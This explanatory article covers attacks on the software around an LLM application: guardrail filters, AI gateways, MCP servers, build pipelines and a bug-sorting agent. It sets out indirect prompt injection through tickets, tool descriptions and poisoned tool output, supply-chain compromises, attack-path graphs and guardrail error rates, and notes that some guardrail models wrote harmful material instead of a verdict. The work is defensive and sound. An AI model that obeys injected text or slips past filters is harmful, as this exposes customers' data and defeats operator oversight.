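# Attacks on the components around an AI application: guardrail models, classifiers, MCP servers and DevOps tooling

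## The components around a language model and why they are attacked

A company that offers its customers a language model also relies on other programs to screen the text that goes in and comes out, fetch the data the model needs, store the keys to the services it uses, and build and release each new version. A *supporting component* is any software that a deployed language-model application relies on besides the main model and the application's own code. An attacker who takes over one of these components can often read customers' data or change what the application does without having to manipulate the main model.

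Most companies build an application around somebody else's model instead of training their own. Russel Van Tuyl, who runs consulting services at the security firm SpecterOps, writes in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) that the result is usually some version of a chatbot. A user types into a web page, and the application sends the text to a model provider. A team has also connected the application to internal documents, a ticketing system, email or a cloud account. Van Tuyl describes what is behind the chat window as "a chain of identities, tokens, trust relationships, and permissions".

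### A support assistant and its parts

A hypothetical parcel company has a customer-support assistant on its website. As is common, a large language model from an outside provider writes the answers.

The company uses two guardrail models, which are separate models or classifiers that judge inputs or outputs and can block, flag or change them. The input filter reads each customer message before the main model does, and the output classifier reads each answer before the customer does. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. Jason Haddix, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems with permission), distinguishes classifiers from guardrails in Joe South's interview *Hackers Cracked AI Security*. He says a classifier judges the intent of a conversation, while a guardrail works more like a firewall and drops known kinds of attack, sometimes by matching patterns and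 sometimes with a security model of its own.

The next component is the AI gateway, a service that routes the company's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. These keys are *credentials*, a term that covers any password, key or token that grants access to a system. Many credentials work for anyone who presents them, so a thief with a copy can pass as the company.

The main model can only produce text, so it needs tools to look anything up. The assistant gets these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. The *host* is the application the user deals with, in this case the support assistant. Inside the host, an MCP *client* manages the connection to each *server*, a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. For every tool,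 the server provides a *tool description*, a text that explains to the model what the tool does. The model's input includes these descriptions alongside the company's instructions.

The company uses three MCP servers. The weather server is public software by an outside author, which a developer installed because storms delay parcels. The ticket server reads and writes the company's internal support tickets. The customer-database server looks up names, addresses and orders, using a database password that it stores. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns about programs like the weather server, which seems the least risky of the three. In its example, a team deploys a trivial weather tool without restrictions because it only handles forecasts, and somebody later repurposes it to process sensitive data about the people or assets at a location.

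### One request

A customer writes that her parcel was due yesterday, and asks where it is and whether the storm will hold it up any longer.

1. The web application receives the message, checks that she has signed in, and hands the text to the input filter.
2. The input filter scores how likely the text is to be an attack or a forbidden request. It either refuses the message or lets it through.
3. The application assembles the main model's input: the company's standing instructions, the tool descriptions from all three servers, the conversation so far and the new message. It sends the bundle to the gateway with an internal key.
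4. The gateway checks the internal key, picks a provider, attaches the provider's key and forwards the request.
5. The main model reads the bundle and returns requests for tools. It wants the customer's order, any earlier tickets about the parcel, and the forecast for the depot's town.
6. The MCP client turns each request into a protocol message and sends it to the right server. Each server does its lookup, with its own credential if it needs one, and returns the result.
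7. The application adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again through the gateway. This time the model drafts an answer.
8. The output classifier reads the draft and decides whether it contains, say, another customer's address. If it passes, the application displays it.

NVISO (2026), a security company, groups everything that runs before the model or its data lookups into a single input checkpoint, meant to stop direct prompt injection, oversized inputs, misuse of the programming interface and users who have not signed in. In the parcel company's design, this checkpoint misses the order, the tickets and the forecast because they all arrive after the input filter has run. Unless the company adds another check, the main model is the first component to read them.

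This matters because of *prompt injection*, which is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from the data they work on, but *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, explains that current language models have no such separation. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat and indirect when the attacker leaves it somewhere the model will later look. For example, the sender of the parcel could also file a ticket about it that includes a sentence addressed to the assistant. The recipient's innocent question would then bring that sentence into the model's input.

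nccdavid drew a blunt conclusion: designers should treat the model itself as a potential attacker, and deny it anything they would deny to an attacker. For the parcel company that means the customer-database server should return only the signed-in customer's records, whatever the model asks for. A better filter is no substitute. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, called guardrails statistical measures and denied that they are security boundaries. A filter that stops most attacks still lets some through, and an attacker can usually try again. The access rule holds every time, provided the company has programmed it correctly.

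### One release

The other path through the system starts when a developer changes how the assistant displays delivery dates. She uploads the change to the code repository, the company's shared store of source code, and a colleague reviews it. The upload triggers the *build pipeline*, the automated jobs that test, package and release software. Engineers also call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery.

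Each *build job* is a list of commands that a machine, often a temporary one, runs. The first job fetches the new code, then downloads the outside software it depends on from a *package registry*, a public store such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) where developers find packages by name and version. The weather server is one of these packages. If the company has *pinned* it to an exact version or, more strictly, to a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content), the job downloads the same code as last week. Otherwise, the job may download whatever the weather server's author, or somebody with the author's password, published most recently. Later jobs run the tests and bundle the result. The last one holds a credential for the company's live servers and uses it to replace the running version.

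The same pipeline has an AI agent that sorts bug reports. It decides how urgent each report is and which team should have it, then writes a label into the repository. For this it needs access to a model and a token for the repository. Anyone can file a bug report, so the agent reads text from strangers while holding a credential inside the system that releases the company's software. Van Tuyl argues that once a system both reads untrusted content and takes actions, the gap between reading and executing "becomes the whole problem". Van Tuyl points to a real incident of this type, "Clinejection", which involved the AI coding tool Cline and in which indirect prompt injection overlapped with a supply-chain problem. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust.

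The two paths are connected because the pipeline also builds and configures the filters, the gateway and the MCP servers. A hostile change that gets through the pipeline affects every later conversation, while a hostile chat message may spoil only one. Such a change can switch off the input filter as easily as it can adjust a minor setting.

### Why attackers choose these components

Attackers target the components around a language model mostly for the keys they hold. These components connect systems, and each connection needs a credential. *The New Perimeter*, a May 2026 issue of Haddix's newsletter Executive Offense, lists what an attacker can find on the machine of a developer who works with current AI tools: keys for every model provider the organisation uses, cloud credentials, pipeline tokens and the right to publish packages. Attackers seem to have noticed. Haddix describes malicious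 code, from an incident involving the password manager Bitwarden, that searched for AI coding tools by name and checked whether each was logged in, which a general password stealer has no reason to do. Attackers also compromised LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, in 2026.

A component's value to an attacker depends on its permissions, which tend to be broad. ClawHub is a marketplace for "skills", add-ons for the AI agent platform OpenClaw. By default, a skill can read files, use email and run commands on the user's machine. In February 2026, according to Executive Offense, the security company Snyk found a malicious skill on ClawHub that users had downloaded 7,743 times. After ClawHub removed it, the attacker returned under a nearly identical name.

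Attackers also exploit trust that nobody re-examines. The NSA lists "implicit trust relationships" among the main risks of systems built on MCP, meaning that one agent accepts another's output as valid without checking it. People trust vendors in a similar way. Executive Offense traces the April 2026 breach of Vercel, a web-hosting company, to malware that had infected an employee of Context.ai, a supplier of AI office software, two months earlier. A Vercel employee had connected a work account to that software through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside another without the user's password, and had granted it broad access to Google Workspace. The attacker used the resulting token to enter Vercel's Workspace and obtained internal settings and a limited set of customer credentials.

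Supporting components also get less scrutiny than the main model. Haddix writes in the same issue that most organisations do not patch their AI tools because they do not think of them as targets. Sometimes there is no patch to install. In February 2026, researchers disclosed that any extension in Cursor, an AI code editor, could read the keys and session tokens that the editor stored unencrypted, and its maker had not fixed this by late April. The NSA adds that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. Haddix's remark about patching is an impression from client work, and his firm sells the assessments he recommends, so it is weaker evidence than the incidents. The incidents establish that attackers do target these components, but not how often they do so compared with attacking models directly.

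### Old techniques on new software

Many of the people who test these systems see little new in the attacks. Van Tuyl said he was mostly finding old mistakes rather than new AI failures. The attacker compromises an identity, works out what it can access, steals a token, moves to the next system and repeats the process. His example is the breach of Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot product similar to the parcel company's assistant. Without needing an AI-specific exploit, the attackers got credentials from one environment, used them to steal OAuth tokens, and used the tokens to reach further systems and sensitive data.

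Other testers report similar problems. In the AI deployments that SRLabs' *AI Security* describes, the easiest way in was a debugging page left switched on, a service account with too many privileges, or an identity token that the assistant should never have held. Haddix told South about a chat interface that streamed its logs to every user's browser, so anyone could read other people's conversations in the browser's developer tools. Many of the defences he recommends to clients are also conventional. Besides a guardrail in front of the model and a classifier behind it, he recommends ordinary input checks on the web application, safe encoding of its output, and access control for each user on databases and agents. He guesses that even all of these together would leave a company only about 98 per cent protected.

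The NSA sees more that is new. It agrees that authentication, authorisation and input validation remain necessary, but holds that agentic systems bring risks which established defences do not adequately address, such as agents calling new tools while running or information leaking from one task into another. Some of these risks are also familiar, since programs trusted each other too readily long before MCP. Only prompt injection lacks a good precedent, as Van Tuyl concedes. He compares it to social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing things. For example, a misleading description of a function in older software could fool the programmer who read it, whereas a misleading tool description in an MCP system can steer the running application.

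Testing has to change as well, because a model may respond differently to the same input. Van Tuyl advises testers to log everything and repeat each attack several times. One failed attempt against the parcel company's assistant would prove very little, whereas logging in once with a stolen database password is enough to show that the password works.

### How the surroundings became a step in testing

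"AI red teaming" long meant mostly trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden text. Some security firms took a wider view early on. In February 2024, nccdavid analysed the model as part of an application, with a database behind it and users in front, and considered what an attacker could reach through it. Haddix, who heads the security firm Arcanum, then made attacking the surrounding components a separate step in testing. The listing for his course *Attacking AI* (2025) advertises a "seven point methodology" drawn from the firm's assessments in 2024 and 2025. The exact list is uncertain, because Video Highlight's *Hacking AI is TOO EASY (this should be illegal)*, a machine-made summary of a 2025 video with him, lists six steps. In that version, the tester first identifies the system's inputs, then attacks the ecosystem around the application, and only then attacks the model.

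Haddix took the same approach at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2025, where his keynote covered the entire ecosystem of AI-assisted applications, according to Conference Intel's *Attacking AI*. Arcanum also publishes a map of the components that surround AI in large companies, so that testers remember to put them in scope. By February 2026, the description of Haddix's webcast *Attacking AI* (2026) named agents, plugins, supply-chain components and "DevOps layers" (the tools teams use to build and run software).

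In an *assumed breach* exercise, testers start with access that a real attacker might have gained, such as a stolen password or a foothold on the network, and see how much further they can get. Executive Offense now adds a developer's machine with AI tools on it to the usual starting points. Haddix reports that clients are consistently surprised when his team maps what an attacker could reach from there, because they had thought of those tools as productivity software.

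## Mapping what each component can reach

A company can draw this kind of map of its own systems before a tester or an attacker does. The first step is an inventory of every supporting component, with enough detail to work out what someone could do after taking it over. The NSA recommends listing all MCP agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known security problems, so that teams can react quickly when researchers announce a flaw. In May 2026, for example, attackers published a malicious version of a Python package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM could tell its users that they didn't need to take any action, because its gateway calls Mistral's service directly and never loads the package.

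Seeing where an attack could spread requires knowing what each component can reach, as well as its version. Van Tuyl suggests asking four questions about any AI deployment: which identity the company gave it, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when somebody abuses that access. In his experience, most teams underestimate how much access these systems accumulate over time.

### What to record

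Each entry needs an owner, meaning a person or team who can answer for the component and switch it off. It also needs the exact version, the source, the credentials, what the component can read and change, and whose text it places before the model. Part of the parcel company's inventory might look like this:

| Component | Owner | Version and source | Credentials | Can read | Can change | Whose text it places before the model |
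|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Security team | Pinned, outside supplier | None | Every customer message | Which messages get through | Nobody's |
| Weather server | Nobody | Latest, package registry | None | Place names in lookups | Nothing | The package's author, the forecast service |
| Ticket server | Support team | Pinned, in-house | Ticket-system token | All tickets | All tickets | Anyone who can file a ticket |
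| Customer-database server | Data team | Pinned, in-house | Database password | All customer records | All customer records | Customers, through their names and addresses |
| Bug-sorting agent | Engineering team | Pinned, outside supplier | Repository token, model key | Bug reports, code | Labels, code | Anyone who files a bug report |

The entries should record what each credential permits, which is often more than the component uses. In this example, the customer-database server only looks up records, but its password also lets it change them. The bug-sorting agent only writes labels, but its token also lets it change code.

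Copies of credentials can also extend what a component can reach, and a log store may hold some that nobody meant to give it. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug in how its gateway logged guardrail results. If a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, the log could include API keys in plain text, and the keys could then spread to spending logs and monitoring systems.

The last column is easy to get wrong because the person who runs a server is often not the person who writes the text it passes to the model. A customer who types an instruction into the name field of her account can put text before the model, even though the data team wrote all of the server's code. Tool descriptions are another channel. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not validate these descriptions and that the definition of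 a tool's inputs can also contain free text.

### Four ways a compromise travels

An attacker who controls one component can use stolen credentials to move to the next. For example, an attacker who breaks into the customer-database server can copy the database password and log in from another machine. This access lasts until the company changes the password, even if it removes the attacker from the server. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in four other countries, warns that attackers can steal keys when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly.

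A compromise also spreads when one component runs code from another. If someone publishes a malicious version of the weather package, the parcel company's build job runs it on a machine that also holds the credential for the live servers, and the code can use whatever the job can use. This can also happen during an ordinary connection, as with a flaw Shen and colleagues describe in mcp-remote, a package for connecting to MCP servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it.

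The third route is text that a model follows as instructions. A compromised weather server could return a forecast containing a request to look up other customers' orders. The weather server has no database password and no connection to the database server, but the assistant can use both servers and may pass the request to the database server. According to the NSA, researchers demonstrated this kind of attack by connecting an AI application to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server, whose tool descriptions got the application to expose the user's messages.

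Finally, a component can pass on a false verdict. An attacker who has tampered with the input filter can make it score their messages as harmless. The filter holds no credentials and runs no code on the other machines, but the application acts on its score and lets the attack through. Agents can rely on each other's outputs in the same way. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, a company's agents come to rely on its procurement agent's approvals, and an attacker who compromises a low-risk tool connected to that agent can approve payments without triggering alerts.

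This distinction matters for repair, because a new database password locks out anyone who stole the old one but doesn't stop a ticket's text from steering the assistant every time somebody opens the ticket.

### From the inventory to a graph

The inventory becomes a directed graph if each component is a node and an arrow runs from A to B whenever an attacker who controls A could then use B for their own purposes. The *reach* of A is the set of all nodes an attacker can get to by following arrows from A. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in AI agents, defines a similar concept, impact scope, as all the resources that a user or program can access in a graph of permissions.

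A security map often needs arrows in both directions between two components. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) uses a similar graph to track failures among a bank's AI agents, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. The paper proves that under its rules a failure blocks exactly the agents downstream of it. In its simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. One-way arrows are enough for errors, which flow from a tool to whatever uses it. But an attacker can also move from the assistant to a database that it is allowed to query.

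Suppose the parcel company has twelve supporting components, each on its own machine. Besides those already described, they include a log store and a program that backs up the customer database every night. The graph's other two nodes are the assistant (the web application and the main model together) and the customer database (everybody's records). Suppose also that the company has not yet restricted the customer-database server to the signed-in customer's records.

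| Node | Leads directly to | How |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Assistant | False verdict |
| Output classifier | No other node | |
| AI gateway | Assistant | Text added to the model's input |
| Weather server | Assistant | Text |
| Ticket server | Assistant | Text |
| Customer-database server | Customer database, assistant | Credential, text |
| Package registry | Build pipeline | Executed code |
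| Code repository | Build pipeline | Executed code |
| Build pipeline | Assistant, both guardrail models, gateway, three MCP servers | Credential for the live servers |
| Bug-sorting agent | Code repository | Credential |
| Log store | No other node, if the logs contain no keys | |
| Backup program | Customer database | Credential |
| Assistant | Customer database, ticket server | Lookups for any customer, text in new tickets |

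You can manually find everything the bug-sorting agent can reach by starting at its row, marking every node it leads to, and doing the same for each newly marked node until no new ones appear.

1. The agent leads to the code repository.
2. The repository leads to the build pipeline.
3. The pipeline leads to seven nodes: the assistant, the input filter, the output classifier, the gateway and the three MCP servers.
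4. The assistant and the customer-database server lead to the customer database. Every other arrow from these seven ends at a node that already has a mark.

The agent that labels bug reports can therefore reach ten of the other thirteen nodes, including every customer's records. The weather server can reach three: the assistant, the ticket server and the customer database. The graph contains a loop because the assistant can read tickets it wrote earlier, but the loop isn't a problem because each node needs to be marked only once. Narayanan and Nagaraj's method does not allow loops, so they replace a looping agent with a separate copy for each round.

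Ten of the twelve components can reach the customer database. The exceptions are the output classifier and the log store. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and their tools, labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and whatever has to be true for it to work, which makes it easier to see where a defence would cut a path. Three changes would help the parcel company a great deal:

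- If the customer-database server returns only the signed-in customer's records, the arrow from the assistant to everybody's records disappears. The input filter, the gateway, the weather server and the ticket server then lose their route.
- If the bug-sorting agent's token permits only labels, the agent can no longer change code.
- If the company pins the weather package to a hash, a new malicious version in the registry does not enter the build.

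Only the customer-database server, the backup program, the code repository and the build pipeline can still reach all the records. But a poisoned forecast could expose the records of the customer who is chatting at the time. Pinning a version helps only if that version is clean.

### What the changes do to the odds

If an outside attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each of the twelve components in a year, and these events are independent, the chance that all twelve stay safe is 0.98^12, or about 78.5%. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore about 21.5%. The 2% figure is chosen for simple arithmetic, and real components will differ.

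Most of those compromises matter less if they cannot spread. If each component has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, and ten components can reach the customer database, the yearly chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 - 0.98^10, or about 18.3%. If only four can reach it, the chance is 1 - 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. Restricting access in this way cuts the risk to customer records by more than half, even if each component remains as easy to break into as before.

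Two components are independent if compromising one does not make compromising the other more likely. Shared software breaks this independence. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package, and Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists nine projects that depended on it directly, including several agent frameworks and a guardrails library. If the parcel company had used LiteLLM as its gateway and built its input filter on that library, one malicious download could have compromised both. Shared credentials also break independence. If the backup program and the customer-database server use the same password, an attacker who steals it from one can do anything to the database that the other can.

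The 7.8% figure depends relatively little on whether the components are compromised independently. With four components at 2% each, the chance of at least one compromise ranges from 2%, if all four are always compromised together, to at most 8%. The chance of several being compromised at once depends much more on independence. Two independent components would both be compromised in the same year with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If they are always compromised together, the chance is 2%, fifty times higher. A company that expects its output classifier to catch whatever a compromised input filter lets through should therefore check what software the two have in common.

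### Which components to assess first

The order depends on how much an attacker would gain from a component and how easily an outsider could reach it. The graph shows the potential gain. For exposure, the inventory should show who can send text to the component, whether it is open to the internet, whether it updates itself from an outside source, and whether anyone looks after it.

In the original version of the parcel company's graph, the bug-sorting agent comes first because it has the largest reach and any stranger can send it text. The weather package comes next because it is unpinned and an attacker can reach nine nodes from it. The code repository reaches as many nodes as the package registry, but an outsider would first have to steal an employee's access. The output classifier and the log store can wait if somebody has checked the logs for keys.

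Ranking components by the number of nodes they reach is a rough method and sometimes gives the wrong order. The backup program reaches only one node, but that node holds every customer's records. Automated rankings can also stop searching too soon. *MemSentry* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on agents' memory, ranks assets by the share of a network that an attacker could reach from each. In its test graph, which has 20 assets and 28 arrows, the top asset leads to 11 others and scores 0.60. But *MemSentry* limits its search to three steps, so it would miss the four-step path from the bug-sorting agent to the customer database.

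Narayanan and Nagaraj also score how much harm each agent could do. They multiply its potential impact, from 1 to 10, by its autonomy, from 1 to 5, and give the result a weight of 0.6. They then add a score for its tools, with a weight of 0.4, and cap that score at 20 so that a large number of harmless tools cannot dominate the total. A document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 out of a possible 38, which puts it in the lowest tier.

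The cap is sensible, but the weights suit a bank worried about bad trades better than a company worried about data theft. A tool that makes irreversible changes counts for 5 points and one that reads internal data for only 0.5, so a program that can read every customer's address would be rated almost harmless. Trend Micro points out that read access can be dangerous in security scanners, which need broad access to settings and secrets. An attacker who compromises a scanner can collect credentials through access that the company granted on purpose. Scanners therefore belong near the top of any ranking by reach, even if they cannot change any files.

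### How inventories fail

Developers often set up MCP servers without telling anyone. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, includes these "Shadow MCP Servers" in its beta list of the ten main MCP risks. A developer starts a server for an experiment, often with a default password and loose permissions, and the company never puts it through its normal checks. The NSA recommends regular network scans for such servers. Because a server may change the port (the numbered channel) it listens on, the security team should compare each scan with the last.

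A company can also require agents and servers to be registered before they can run. ASD's ACSC advises comparing the register with the agents in operation and refusing access to any agent or key not in the register. Microsoft's *MCP09* applies the idea to its Azure cloud, where a policy can block any MCP server that lacks an approval tag, and recurring searches can find servers without an owner. Both the policy and the searches may miss a server on a developer's laptop, outside the systems they cover.

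Experimental tools become more dangerous when people forget about them, because their credentials keep working. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that an attacker got control of LiteLLM's code repositories in October 2026 with a leaked key to an internal tool for running AI agents. An inventory should therefore list each tool until somebody has shut it down and revoked its keys.

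Indirect dependencies are harder to see, since nobody at the company chose them. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists a legitimate MCP server that turns malicious through a package it relies on, while its own code stays the same. According to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, the researcher who found the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 had never installed LiteLLM directly; an MCP plugin in the Cursor code editor had pulled it in.

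Automated tools can fill some of these gaps. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent's source code and lists the prompts, models, tools, memory and other agents connected to it. To find a dependency such as LiteLLM inside a plugin, the company still needs a software bill of materials, which lists all the packages inside each program. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scanning agents' configuration files after every change and on a schedule, and having a person review any agent that depends on an unregistered system. The scan will miss any connection that a developer left out of those files.

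Shared caches are hard to map because a list of programs has no obvious place for them. Two components that never call each other can still exchange data through a folder that both can write to, such as a cache shared between build jobs. *ACaM* (2026), a method for tracing data through agents' code, represents each such channel as its own node, with arrows for every component that reads or writes it. If two tools use the same helper function, it also counts the function as part of both, since a change made for one tool can affect the other.

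## Measuring how well a guardrail model works

The parcel company's input filter checks every customer message. Even if nobody tampers with it, it will let some attacks through and block some ordinary questions about parcels. The company needs to know how often each error happens on its own traffic, and it can rarely learn that from a supplier's accuracy figure.

### From text to a decision

Many guardrail models are language models trained to answer with a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw score for every word it could write next, and an application can turn the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a platform for running guardrail models, gives the probability of "unsafe" as e^u / (e^s + e^u), where u is the raw score for "unsafe"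 and s is the raw score for "safe".

If u is 1 and s is 2, the probability is about 0.27. The application blocks the message if this probability exceeds a threshold, so the same model output leads it to allow the message at a threshold of 0.5 and block it at 0.2.

Some filters leave little room for adjustment. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts controversial text as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. Guards that write out their reasoning first can be hard to adjust for a different reason, which is that their scores cluster at the extremes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one, leaving almost none in between for a threshold to separate. When its false positive rate was held to 1%, the guard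 kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful content.

A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of messages with that score are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best models at telling safe from unsafe text, but that their confidence was less reliable than that of another model, LLaDA-Guard. A company should therefore set the threshold by measuring errors on real examples.

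### Error rates when attacks are rare

The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. *Precision* is the share of blocked requests that are harmful.

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

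| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so the filter blocks about eleven harmless requests for every attack it stops. Its accuracy, the share of all requests it classifies correctly, is still 99.0%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.9%.

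In general, if a fraction p of requests is harmful, the detection rate is D and the false-positive rate is F, precision equals pD / (pD + (1 − p)F). If half the requests in a supplier's test set are harmful, the same filter has a precision of 98.9%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect with a detector from another field. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets in which its target was common. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% of items were targets, its precision was 18.3%, compared with the formula's prediction of 17.7%.

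Lowering a guardrail model's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. *Conf-Guard* (2026) measured this tradeoff in a test where Llama Guard 3 had to spot attacks spread over several messages while seeing only the latest one.

| Harmless conversations refused | Attacks missed | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | ±2.2 |
| 5% | 79.8% | ±8.5 |
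| 10% | 74.2% | ±9.3 |
| 15% | 65.2% | ±10.1 |

This was a hard test, and the same model does better on more obvious attacks. But no threshold in the table would suit the parcel company. If the model refused 15% of harmless requests, it would turn away about 150,000 of the 999,000 and still miss most attacks.

*TWGuard* (2026) reports from field experience that false positives make a product noticeably worse to use and more expensive to maintain. Much lower false positive rates are possible, at least for a filter with a narrow purpose. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters meant mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month of real traffic, the new version refused 0.05% of harmless queries, down from 0.38% for the previous version. If the parcel company's filter could reach 0.05% and still detect 90% of attacks,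 it would block about 500 harmless requests in a million instead of 9,990, and its precision would rise to 64%.

Anthropic screens traffic in two stages. A check that takes little compute screens all traffic, and a stronger classifier makes the final decision about anything suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only passes requests on to the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier two-stage version that sent about 10% of traffic to the stronger classifier.

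### Adding a second filter

The parcel company might instead add a second filter and block a message if either filter flags it. If the new filter also misses 10% of harmful requests, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, it misses 10 of the 100 that got past the first. But it could miss 60 of those 100 and still have an overall miss rate of 10%, if it misses only 40 of the 900 requests that the first filter catches. A supplier's figures for each filter alone would be the same in both cases.

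Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safety checks miss the same harmful actions. The test used 560 actions by AI agents that a safety check should block, such as deleting a production database. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, or 29 actions. Using judges from different companies helped little.

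A judge combined with a set of fixed text-matching rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of check, but the rules missed 52.9% of a collection of cloud and infrastructure actions that they weren't written for. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the combination with three judges caught no additional cases because the judges had already caught them.

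Language models often make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. To find out how many attacks two filters both miss, a company has to count them directly. The 60% figure doesn't give that share, because a filter that misses an attack has only one wrong answer to give.

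Adding a second filter also increases false alarms. If two filters each block 1% of harmless requests independently, together they block 1.99%, or about 19,900 in the example. The pair would catch 990 attacks instead of 900, but precision would fall from 8% to under 5%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found the same trade-off in detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

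### Ten models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten publicly available guardrail models, running each once on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. The table lists the nine models for which Young compares results on the public prompts with results on the new ones. Its last two columns cover all the prompts together.

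| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% | 77.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% | 44.9% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% | 44.8% |
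| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% | 32.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% | 49.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% | 21.8% |

Every model did worse on the new prompts, and Young suspects that some models had seen the public ones in training. But more than a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through scores much higher on the public set. This difference accounts for nearly all of the apparent decline of Llama Guard 3 8B, which is such a filter. If it had allowed 97.3% of harmless prompts and blocked 21.8% of harmful ones in both groups, it would have scored about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones.

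The mix of prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's score of 33.8% on the new prompts. At its overall rates, it should have scored about 83%. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, much smaller than that gap. It is unclear whether the cause is training on public tests or harder prompts. The new prompts may have been harder because Young chose styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

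Young recommends judging filters by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts, which favours Granite Guardian 3.2. That seems wrong, since this model blocked only half of the harmful prompts and allowed only two thirds of the harmless ones. Accuracy on the new prompts is also misleading by itself, because a filter that blocked everything would score 93%.

Two models also sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of giving a verdict, writing the material they should have blocked. Nemotron Safety did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%, according to an automated search for long, conversational replies that Young spot-checked by hand. An application should accept only the verdicts it expects and never display any other output from a filter.

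### Specialised filters

A general filter has to learn many unrelated rules, such as those against an agent deleting emails without permission and a customer writing threats. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several specialized filters would do better than a single general one.

The researchers first built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets, covering 15 categories of unsafe content. Three language models from different companies labelled every sample. Their labels matched completely on 20,133 samples, and people settled the remaining 12,327 (38%). This suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a single model to label its test data.

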